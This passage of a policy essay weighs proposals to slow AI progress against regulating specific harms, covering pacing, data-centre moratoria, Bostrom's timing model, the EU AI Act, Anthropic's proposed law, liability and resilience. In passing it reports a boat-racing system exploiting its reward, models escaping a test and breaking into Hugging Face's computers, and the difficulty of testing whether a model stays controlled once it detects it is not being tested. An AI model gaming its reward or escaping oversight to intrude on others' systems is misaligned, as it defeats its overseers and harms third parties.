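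Leicht favours pacing and sorts the possible rules into three types. He expects the speed of AI to frighten politicians sooner or later, and they will then want a clever way to slow it. He worries that if nobody has worked out the details by then, they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down one or two companies or banning the release of new models.

A ban on releases would be a poor way to slow a dangerous kind of progress, because companies could go on using new models internally to build better ones. A politician who measured the speed of AI by what was on sale would think the ban had worked, since the public would see new models less often. IFP warns that a growing gap between the models a company keeps for itself and those it sells could give it a great deal of economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion.

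### Three replies

Advocates of slowing can answer that aims are always vague at the start. Governments improved public health and air quality without starting from an exact definition of either.

Clean air is a good test of this objection because the phrase once left unclear whose air should be clean, much as "slowing AI" leaves open the question "slower for whom?" Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, American regulators limited the concentration of certain pollutants in the air. Some power companies met the limits near their plants by building taller chimneys, which carried the sulphur dioxide away and contributed to acid rain hundreds of miles downwind. Congress restricted the practice in 1977. Legislators had started with a vague aim and made it more exact as they learned, and few people would say they should have waited for an exact aim before acting.

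But they could correct the law because everyone knew what clean air was for. When the chimneys moved the pollution to other people's lungs and lakes, the failure was obvious. Hardly anyone wants slow AI for its own sake, the way people want clean air and good health. If a slowdown moves research from a careful company to a careless one, we can tell whether it has failed only by going back to the reason for wanting it. The comparison does show that a vague aim can start useful work. A government might reasonably use "slower AI" as a reason to train inspectors or develop ways of checking what chips are doing before it knows which development it may need to slow, but it could not use that aim to choose between the compute cap and the data-centre ban.

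Another reply is that nobody serious aims to slow AI in general. Grace wrote about slowing *dangerous* AI. That narrower aim excludes licensing medical AI, unless the tools themselves are the danger, and counts heavily against a ban that would affect every user of a data centre. But most of the ranking then depends on the word "dangerous". To apply it, a legislator has to know which systems are dangerous and how, and she is then judging measures by how much danger they reduce.

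Grace might not welcome this defence. She complained that people were uncomfortable with the plain aim of slowing AI and considered it only when it was presented under another name. She had a point, since a broad label is a sensible way to collect neglected options, though it is less useful for assessing them.

Lifland and colleagues give the most exact reply. They define pacing in terms of when developers build AIs above a stated level of capability in a stated jurisdiction. Once the level and jurisdiction are chosen, measures can be ranked by how much delay they would cause. For example, if the level is an AI that can do all the work of a software engineer and the jurisdiction is the United States, the six measures can be ranked by how many months each would add before an American company builds such an AI. Medical licensing would add none, and the export controls probably none. The effect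 of the data-centre ban depends on the level. The ban would add little if companies could reach the level next year with chips they already have, but it might add years if the level requires buildings nobody has started.

This definition does keep a meaningful sense of slowing, because measures can be ranked by how long they delay a particular event. But the ranking doesn't show which measures are better, since one that adds seven months might do much more damage than one that adds six. The definition also gives no reason to pick one level over another. That choice depends on a view about what AIs above the level might do, and Lifland and colleagues supply one, since they want to minimise the risk to human survival. They describe a pause, minimum shares of compute for other uses, and limits on automated research as imperfect proxies for lowering risk. They would prefer a limit on risk itself,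 if regulators could run it competently. Under that limit, a company with strong evidence of safety would have a reason to advance, so minimising risk would sometimes mean going faster.

IFP's version of pacing is even less about slowing AI progress. It would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, talent and compute would shift from that research to safety work, defences against new dangers, or wider use of existing AI. IFP says capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

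IFP offers five criteria for near-term measures. A measure should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appear. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. A legislator who applied these criteria would quickly reject the data-centre ban and seriously consider a waiting period that bound every frontier company, without needing to know which of the two slowed AI more.

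## The risk that any measure that slows AI is supported whatever its cost

Someone who wants slower AI may struggle to say which of two measures is better, but she can often say which would cause more delay. If she starts to choose measures only by how much delay they cause, she will ignore their downsides. She may end up backing a bill that does a lot of damage and hardly reduces any risk.

### How delay takes the place of safety

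People can gradually come to support any measure that slows AI, whatever harm it does, without anyone being dishonest. It starts with the reasonable belief that more time would make AI safer. Nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so campaigners count months of delay, or laws passed, as signs of progress. Donors then fund the groups that seem to cause delay, and voters who are frightened of AI reward politicians who obstruct it. None of them can measure the harm done when medical software arrives late or a laboratory can't afford a safety experiment, so they don't count those losses. Eventually people who want to restrict AI for other reasons notice that they can attract money and votes by presenting their measures as ways to slow it.

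The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Past relationships between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy had broken down when the Bank of England tried to use them. Goodhart warned that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the idea that a measure stops tracking its goal once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

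Delay and safety often go together. When a company holds a model back for two months to test it, the model arrives later and is probably safer. But a legislature that sought the most delay would find different measures, such as a ban on data centres, which doesn't require anyone to test anything. The delay could be real and still do little for safety, so this is a different problem from companies gaming a limit on compute.

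*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models mathematically how the effect of a pause depends on how people use the time. It separates the danger of moving to a more capable system from the danger of living with existing systems. A pause stops the first danger while the second continues, starting at a rate of *w* per month. Safety research during the pause adds *m* units of knowledge a month, and the danger shrinks as knowledge grows. A pause of *δ* months therefore adds *w*(1 − e^(−*mδ*))/*m* to the total danger, but it makes everything the company does afterwards safer.

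If research achieves nothing, *m* is zero, and the pause adds *w* times *δ* of risk with no benefit. At an invented danger of 0.1% a month, a year's pause would add about 1.2 percentage points of risk. If *m* is 0.1, a year's pause adds only as much danger as seven months at the starting rate, and the company resumes with a year of useful research done. Someone who counted only months of delay would rate the two pauses equally.

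### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous kind of model will arrive in 24 months if nobody passes a law, and each month of safety research at the normal pace lowers the chance that the model causes a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented. A legislature is choosing between a ban on new data centres and a mandatory waiting period for new models.

The ban would delay the model by 12 months and cost $100 billion in lost services. It would also make compute scarce, so safety research would run at three-quarters of its normal pace until the model arrived. The waiting period would delay the model by 8 months and cost $10 billion, without slowing safety research.

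| | Data-centre ban | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 12 months | 8 months |
| Cost | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Safety research done before the model arrives, in months of normal work | 27 | 32 |
| Gain over the 24 months of work done without a law | 3 | 8 |
| Risk removed | 0.3 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Risk removed per $10 billion | 0.03 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

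The ban delays AI more, but the waiting period removes about 27 times as much risk per dollar. If the ban slowed safety research by a third instead of a quarter, researchers would need 36 months to do 24 months' work, so the extra year would produce no additional safety research.

The example leaves out new laws and other preparations, which would count in the ban's favor. Risk removed per dollar is also an imperfect way to compare measures, since a $1,000 leaflet might score best while achieving almost nothing. A legislature that can pass only one measure should ask how much more risk the expensive one removes, and whether that is worth the extra money. In this example, the ban removes less risk than the other measure despite costing more.

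### Baptists and bootleggers

The American economist Bruce Yandle explained in a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation* why bad rules can attract broad support. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought people should not drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, so the bootleggers could benefit without the two groups ever meeting.

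A similar alliance made American air policy more expensive. In 1977 Congress changed the Clean Air Act to make new coal power stations remove a share of the sulphur from their emissions even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups supported this, as did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner western coal. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that the policy cost billions of dollars and could leave some of the air dirtier.

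Many companies could also use slowing AI as a respectable reason to support measures that benefit them. Owners of existing data centres gain from a ban on new ones, because they can charge more when compute is scarcer. A large AI company may welcome a licence that its smaller rivals cannot afford. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short cautionary stories, describes an imaginary law that forbids anyone to train large models without a licence. Freely available models disappear, and everyone has to buy from the leading companies, which use the profits to develop AI faster.

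A measure isn't bad just because some of its supporters stand to gain from it. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales, for example, might reduce drinking even if some of its supporters profit. The danger is that people who sincerely want the stated goal stop checking whether the measure achieves it. A campaign that judges measures only by how much they delay AI has little reason to check.

### Evidence from people who want to slow AI

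In 2022 a LessWrong contributor proposed to "slow down AI with stupid regulations" in his post *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*. He argued that modern societies are very good at producing burdensome rules, even against nearly everyone's interests, citing examples such as restrictive American zoning and Germany's closure of nuclear plants during an energy crisis. He considered these policies harmful, and for that reason thought similar rules would slow AI.

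He suggested a government committee on "AI bias and public welfare" that would have to approve new models, and an onerous review process for academic papers, with new requirements every time something went wrong. Campaigners would publicise bias and lost jobs, although he himself was worried about the end of the world.

Many readers objected. One noted that Germany had replaced its nuclear power with coal, and argued that a careless rule might similarly suppress one form of AI and help another that was more dangerous in ways regulators could not see. Another thought that people who supported rules for reasons they did not believe would lose the public's trust and make it easier for their opponents to be insincere too.

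Replying about a year later, a commenter who appears to be Matthew Barnett questioned whether stupid regulations would gain anything. He expected governments to regulate AI anyway, because most people do not want it to upend their lives and will demand rules once they see that coming. He therefore cared more about making the rules thoughtful, and warned that locking in stupid ones "could make the situation even worse". In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also argues that societies overregulate most technologies. If he is right about the demand for rules, a bad law delays AI less than its supporters think, because another law would have slowed AI anyway. The bad law's faults would still remain, perhaps for decades.

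By then the original author had changed his mind, and said he had been emotional about how little anyone was doing. He now preferred to require that new systems pass safety tests and be reasonably interpretable, meaning people can understand how they work inside. He also wanted an eventual cap on training compute that would fall over time. A single post, especially one whose author changed his mind, is weak evidence about a whole movement, but it shows how a frightened person can come to see the damage a rule does as a reason to support it.

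Another LessWrong commenter knew of two policy proposals that would significantly slow technological progress, and thought they were popular only because most supporters did not realise this. The commenter suggested that people who feared AI could quietly support them, but called the idea "almost-dishonorable" and thought there were better things to do. The commenter declined to name the proposals in public because doing so would make people who want to slow AI look bad. Supporters who do not know that a proposal would slow technological progress cannot weigh the harm this would do them.

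A reader who had seen a draft of Grace's essay reviewed it more than a year later, when it had become influential, at least on LessWrong. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranked it fourth among the posts of its year. The reviewer thought most of its arguments were good, but he had watched people around him argue for slowing AI in a much more rhetorical way than Grace had. The arguments that won support were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. He thought anyone who accepted these as reasons to stop AI should also oppose a large part of all technological progress, which he considered the main force behind humanity's success.

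He felt the pull himself, because he could see how to gain ground by allying with people who had these concerns and did not care much about extinction. He thought such alliances were probably worth making, but he worried that it was hard to be in one without confusing your own beliefs with your allies'. This is one person's impression, and he named no campaign or bill as an example. It carries some weight because he shared Grace's fear of AI and still ranked her essay among the most important of 2022.

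Such an alliance might not even delay AI. In the discussion under Grace's essay, one participant doubted that privacy campaigners who thought the risk of extinction was nonsense would ask for limits on model size. The participant expected them to ask for privacy rules like Europe's, which address their concerns.

### Data-centre moratoria

People who want slower AI have recently had many measures to support in American states. Bernard (2026), who tracks bills about data centres for an environmental justice group, reports in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that legislators in the states and in Congress introduced almost 400 of them in a year. The share of bills that created or increased incentives to build data centres fell from about 32% in his previous count to 11% in the 2026 legislatures. He attributes the change to concern about the environment and quality of life,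 which had merged with a broader backlash against AI.

New York went furthest. In June its legislature passed a bill to halt permits for large data centres for one year (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July, after Governor Kathy Hochul had announced a one-year pause, the AI industry feared that Democrats elsewhere would follow, according to Long and Webb (2026, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*). Virginia lawmakers proposed moratoriums in October (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*). By December some New York lawmakers thought their state's moratorium was too weak. A bill with stringent rules for data centres, supported by environmental advocates and many upstate residents, was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go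 Far Enough*).

These laws may well be sensible answers to local problems. A town that is short of water has a good reason to refuse a building that would use a lot of it, whatever the building's effect on AI. But a one-year halt in one state looks like a poor way to make frontier AI safer, because developers can build in another state, and a model trained in Texas is no less dangerous to New Yorkers than one trained in New York. If many states joined, both the delay and the losses to other users that IFP warned about would grow.

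So far the data center moratoria are better evidence that relabelling is possible than that it has happened. Residents had their own reasons to object and did not need arguments about AI safety. Some politicians do combine the two causes. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, one of his reasons was that it would give democracy a chance to catch up with AI. But *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that the idea had few supporters in Congress the following July, so American politicians were not backing every measure that might slow AI. A state can also stop construction for a year without inspecting any models, and Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold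 the companies accountable.

### What delay costs

The money in the worked example stood for lost services, but people could also die during a long delay if advanced AI would have cured their diseases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI, has made the main attempt to weigh those deaths against the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes his reply to people who think building it would kill everyone: one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

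Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive now. His simplest model compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence, and under its assumptions launching superintelligence can be worthwhile even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%. Suppose, for example, that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence eliminated ageing and disease. A 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise get.

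A critic replied that this would justify killing 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the other 3%. The answer was that the model shows only what happens to average life expectancy, not whether such a risk is acceptable. Bostrom also considers models in which safety improves with time, later years count for less, and each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. High risks often remain worth taking in these models, and giving extra weight to the people who are worst off favours going faster. For many settings of the models, he recommends moving quickly until AI reaches roughly human-level general ability, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

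A similar rough calculation can test whether a delay would save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year, or around 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them (a very generous assumption), a year's delay has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to offset those deaths. The required reduction is somewhat smaller if extinction is already likely. In the worked example, the eight-month waiting period loses about 0.5% of lives and lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, so it passes. The data-centre ban loses 0.75% of lives and lowers the risk by 0.3 points, so it fails even without counting its financial cost.

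People disagree about whether deaths during a delay should count as a harm that regulators cause. In an argument on LessWrong, one person compared a law that blocks medical progress to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The other thought most people would blame the disease, and that nobody has a right to a discovery that scientists haven't made. The answer affects how strongly a government must justify a delay, but not how many people survive, so a legislator comparing two ways to slow AI should count the deaths whichever side she takes.

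The choice of whose interests to count matters more. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and someone who gives those generations a lot of weight could accept decades of delay for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom's forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets that question aside, and in a reply to readers he said he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper shows that delay has a downside even for someone who thinks only about survival. It can't establish the right date to build superintelligence, because it leaves out much of what people disagree about.

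### What advocates of slowing can answer

Advocates can correctly reply that the aim of slowing AI doesn't require ignoring a measure's downsides, even if some campaigners do ignore them. Some of the people who have thought hardest about slowing AI do weigh the downsides, as Scher and colleagues did for their agreement. But the aim doesn't specify how much delay is too much, so people who pursue it have to decide for themselves when to stop. A campaign could set a limit by stating in advance which downsides would make it oppose a measure that slows AI.

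They can also point out that people support targeted rules because of their names. Hardly any politician wants to vote against a bill called child protection, and the laws on Sunday drinking and sulphur both targeted particular problems. In one story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a safety researcher wants to investigate worrying abilities in a new model, but her manager makes her spend her time on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because a narrow law requires a fix. This reply refutes any claim that only a general slowdown attracts careless support. It doesn't show that the two kinds of rule are equally easy to correct, since a law can slow AI exactly as intended and still leave everyone in more danger.

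The strongest reply is that preventing extinction justifies very large costs. Suppose the data-centre ban in the worked example did not affect safety research. It would then reduce the risk by 1.2 percentage points, 0.4 more than the waiting period, for an extra $90 billion. If the catastrophe is extinction, the extra 0.4 points would save 32 million lives in expectation, at less than $3,000 each. American regulators accept costs of more than $10 million to prevent one death. Even on Bostrom's way of counting, the four additional months of delay would cause fewer deaths than they prevented. A legislator who believed these numbers should vote for the ban, even though it is ten times as expensive as the waiting period.

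When the damage to safety research is included, the ban reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points less than the waiting period does. Choosing the ban would then lead to 40 million more deaths in expectation, in addition to costing $90 billion. Someone who fears extinction can reasonably care little about the money, but she has more reason than anyone to find out how a measure affects safety research before supporting it.

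## The case for regulating specific problems on their merits

Supporters of targeted regulation want legislators to identify the harm they mean to prevent before choosing a measure. They would judge a rule that delays AI by the same standard, counting the delay in its favor only if it makes the harm smaller or rarer.

### The method

Suppose criminals use AI to copy people's voices, then call their parents and beg for money. A legislator first has to define the harm precisely enough to measure it. "Misuse of AI" is too broad, but banks and the police can add up what people lose to callers who imitate a relative. Suppose the total is $1 billion a year (this number and those that follow are invented).

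Next she has to show why markets and existing laws don't already prevent it. A company that sells voice-cloning software earns as much from a criminal's subscription as from a film studio's and pays none of the victims' losses, so it has little reason to check its customers. Fraud is already a crime, but the police rarely catch fraudsters who call from abroad. Often this step shows that a new law is unnecessary. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, disputes the common belief that fast technological change calls for fast lawmaking. Where new rules are necessary, the Harvard economist Jason Furman, in *Regulating AI*, would leave them to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and aircraft. He points out that no single agency regulates everything that uses electricity.

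Then she lists the instruments, including any that leave AI alone, and compares what each would prevent with what it would cost.

| Measure | Losses prevented each year | Cost each year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software must check that the speaker has agreed | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Banks hold large first payments for a day | $500 million | $150 million | $350 million |
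| Both | $580 million | $250 million | $330 million |
| Ban on voice cloning | $700 million | $900 million | −$200 million |

The ban prevents the most fraud but is the worst choice, because it also takes the software away from film studios and from patients who have lost their voices. The consent check would be worth adopting on its own, but once the banks hold payments, it prevents only another $80 million of fraud and costs $100 million. So she chooses the bank rule, which doesn't regulate AI. Furman makes the same point about jobs. If AI lowers some people's wages, he would rather use training, wage subsidies and progressive taxes than ask a regulator to guess which inventions will replace workers.

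An assessment of a regulation's downsides has to include the harm from delaying AI's benefits. Furman's examples are cancer deaths from delayed drug discovery and car accidents that self-driving cars would have prevented. Gans (2024) adds that even the prospect of regulation can delay the adoption of AI, so a bill may cause some of this harm before anyone votes on it.

Furman contrasts this method with Europe's "precautionary principle", which he describes as delaying AI until someone proves it absolutely safe. European law is less strict than that, and lets companies sell most AI systems without prior approval. But the contrast is useful because a regulator who requires proof of absolute safety will never approve anything. Weighing risks against benefits lets the regulator ask instead whether a self-driving car, for example, is safer than a human driver.

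The last step is to review the rule after a few years and repeal it if it hasn't worked.

### Why its supporters think it disciplines policy

The results of regulating a specific problem can prove the policy's supporters wrong. If banks start holding payments and people still lose $1 billion a year, the rule has failed, and the bank's critics and the bill's sponsor can read the same figures. A legislator who voted for slower AI has no similar baseline for judging whether the policy worked.

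A targeted rule can also end once the problem it addresses is solved. If phones become good at spotting cloned voices and the fraud stops, there is no reason to keep holding payments. But laws seldom lapse on their own, and many targeted AI laws don't require a review. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) complains that American states often pass AI rules without paying for data on whether they work and without a sunset clause, a date on which the law lapses unless legislators renew it. His example is a proposal in Utah and Washington to make AI companions remind people, in some versions every hour, that they are talking to software. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and people may learn to ignore them along with more important warnings.

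This discipline is weaker for catastrophes that haven't happened yet, because regulators have to rely on a proxy for them too, such as how well a model answers questions about growing viruses. That score is at least more closely related to the danger than the number of months AI progress is delayed, and experts can explain its flaws.

### Rules on uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the largest attempt to regulate AI by what people do with it. The Act imposes almost no requirements on spam filters. Software that sorts job applicants is "high-risk", as are many systems for education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the software.

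Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A week before, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, the delay is meant to ensure the necessary standards are in place. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the amendment through, told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

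Europe's legislators could easily name the harm of a biased program rejecting job applicants, but they found it much harder to settle how a company should show that its program isn't biased. A specific aim doesn't guarantee a specific rule, and applicants will go without the protection for at least 16 months longer than planned.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, or any child sexual abuse material, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

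NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites were still online on the first afternoon of the EU's ban, citing research that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned. Only one, a site under Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The European Commission, which enforces part of the Act, had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such tools from spreading.

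One afternoon's count comes far too soon to show that the ban has failed, but it gives critics a baseline for another count in December 2027. Narrow rules are also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, so the next count should cover visits and victims as well as sites. An owner can close one address and open another the same day.

### When a model has no single use

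A law that regulates AI by its uses is hard to apply to a general model. The journalist Ezra Klein made this objection to the draft AI Act in The New York Times' *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them* (2023), calling the approach a "category error" for general systems. People could use GPT-4 to write code, draw up contracts or plan a political campaign, so rules for each use barely covered the model behind all of them.

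Klein's second, more serious complaint was that rules on uses depend on an AI system staying within the use someone gave it. He imagined someone asking a personal assistant, officially low-risk, for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant causes a disruption that makes a third of the diners cancel. He also cited a real case, in which OpenAI trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game. The system found a lagoon where it could circle forever hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the race.

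European legislators answered the first complaint by adding duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, whoever the customer is. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties on frontier models since 2 August 2026, before the rules on job applications take effect.

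Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer with a stake in several AI companies, argues that governments should regulate the products that use AI models, not the models themselves. He compares a model to an electric motor. Manufacturers can put the same motor in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and governments regulate those products, not the motor. *How should AI be regulated?* sets out his argument alongside a related one from Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that safety is not a property of a model. Attackers can often get round a model's safeguards, and the same safeguards can hinder people with good reasons for asking.

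The comparison with motors works well for a scam email, which is dangerous because of who sends it to whom, but badly for a system that can act. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's computers in July, nobody had yet built them into a product, so a regulator of applications would have had nothing to inspect. The incident supports Klein's second complaint and is a good reason to regulate some dangers at the level of the model.

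### Rules on named dangers

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law of this kind for the United States. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

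Companies would publish their results and, every six months, a report on their overall risks. They would tell the government about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passing, each company would have to hire an independent evaluator with access to its best models and unedited reports. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk.

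Anthropic offers several options for what the government could do next. In one of them, an agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

- the company had not completed or published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working.

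The agency could then fine the company or bar it from deploying more models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. Officials could not block a model merely because they thought it was dangerous. To prevent abuse, a legislature could require them to go to court before acting.

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers from AI but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. A law written then would probably have missed the worst ones. He had seen the same problem with the company's own voluntary rules. When Anthropic fixed a list of safety requirements for future models, the ones that turned out to matter little were likely to take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A statute is much harder to revise than a company's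 own list. Anthropic therefore first supported laws that required only disclosure, and asked for binding rules beyond disclosure once models had become good enough at hacking to threaten banks and infrastructure.

Amodei now compares frontier models to aircraft, which an agency tests before they carry passengers. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, rejects that kind of regulation by comparing models to people. But governments do restrict dangerous abilities in advance, for example by limiting who can keep explosives or anthrax. Under Anthropic's proposal, a model that could design a virus would also pass if its safeguards reliably stopped people from using it to do so.

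A better objection is that nobody can yet run all the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised this objection to another federal blueprint, whose most important requirements relied on evaluation methods that did not exist. Anthropic admits that there is no mature group of independent evaluators either. Testers can measure fairly directly whether a model finds software flaws, but they have a much harder time showing that it will stay under control when it detects that it is no longer in a test. Some of the four named dangers are therefore much readier for regulation than others.

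### Liability

A government can also let people sue for harm after it happens. Suppose a precaution would cost a company $2 million and cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 4%. The precaution prevents $3 million of expected harm, so it's worth taking. A company that never pays for accidents will skip it to save the $2 million. If the company must compensate victims, it will take the precaution, and the regulator doesn't need to know that the precaution exists.

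In 2023 Klein argued against giving AI companies the kind of exemption that social media platforms have from liability for what people post, which he expected the companies to seek. American courts have since begun to hear liability claims against AI companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to proceed with a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Under Anthropic's framework, obeying the new federal rules would not give a company immunity from state lawsuits.

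Liability suits harms that are common, traceable and small enough for a company to pay for, and an epidemic might be none of these. If a model helped someone start one that killed a million people, the damage would be about $10 trillion at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of that before it went bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful. Proving that the epidemic wouldn't have happened without the model's help could also take years.

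The threat of liability can also deter useful things. *How should AI be regulated?* reports the journalist Timothy Lee's worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If Meta had to pay whenever a stranger removed a model's safeguards and did harm, it might stop releasing such models. People who consider open models dangerous would welcome that, but researchers and small companies would lose tools they rely on. A court could reduce the problem by holding Meta liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care, but the court would then need some idea of what counts as reasonable care.

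### Resilience

Sometimes the easiest way to prevent a harm is to protect what an attacker would target. Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy on this approach in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, so they would rather improve spam filters and browsers, which can check where a message comes from and where its links lead. They also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies makes society fragile, because everyone then depends on those companies' defences.

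The second half of Anthropic's framework lists many such measures for biology. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen what customers ask for, and governments would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. Some DNA companies have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but a terrorist can look for one that doesn't, which is a good argument for making screening compulsory. For software, Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as now, each in less than a week.

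These measures work wherever an attack comes from, including a stolen model or a foreign one that no American regulator tested. Respirators would also help in a natural epidemic. A legislator can therefore support these measures without deciding how dangerous AI is, and they hardly slow AI progress.

These measures do less about AI that escapes control. Anthropic calls its own ideas for that danger, and for automated research, less mature. Resilience also takes time to build, so the speed of AI progress still matters. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no need to plan beyond the world their essay describes because they reject the possibility of a sudden takeoff in AI's abilities. If they are right, hospitals and banks can repair their defences as AI improves. But if new models find flaws faster than people can install the repairs, supporters of resilience also have a reason to want slower progress.

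Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded part of this. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Lifland and others who expect much faster progress. Both sides agreed that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one, but still disagreed about how likely one was.

### Cochrane's objection to both camps

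John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks people can rarely foresee even specific harms well enough to regulate them in advance. In a 2024 essay, whose conclusion appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he argued that regulators can't manage unforeseen effects. Others had warned that AI would have complex and unforeseen effects on society, and saw this as a reason for governments to prepare.

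His evidence is historical. The printing press helped bring about the Reformation and a century of war, but also scientific journals and perhaps democracy. *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024) quotes a passage in which he notes that nobody at the time foresaw this, and that the Church was censoring Luther's pamphlets. *Cochrane's Law* (Sooran) quotes him asking whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. Engineers and governments learned those rules from decades of flights and crashes. He also argues that companies tend to capture regulators and use them to keep out competitors.

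He returned to the subject in July 2026, after sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. On a podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said that anyone who wants a regulation should document a market failure, show how the rule would fix it and consider how the regulator might fail. He thought the signatories hadn't named a market failure. He also opposed making companies get a regulator's permission before releasing a model, because he expected officials to begin by checking its output on elections and other sensitive subjects.

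This is targeted regulation with a much higher bar for evidence. It counts against regulating a harm before anyone has suffered it. It also counts against a general slowdown, since someone who can't predict what AI will do can't know that less of it would be better. Advocates of slowing can fairly reply to the second point, as Grace argued, that slowing something takes less understanding than managing it, and that ignorance about a possible disaster is as much a reason for caution as for patience. Cochrane would answer that stopping useful technologies has also done great harm.

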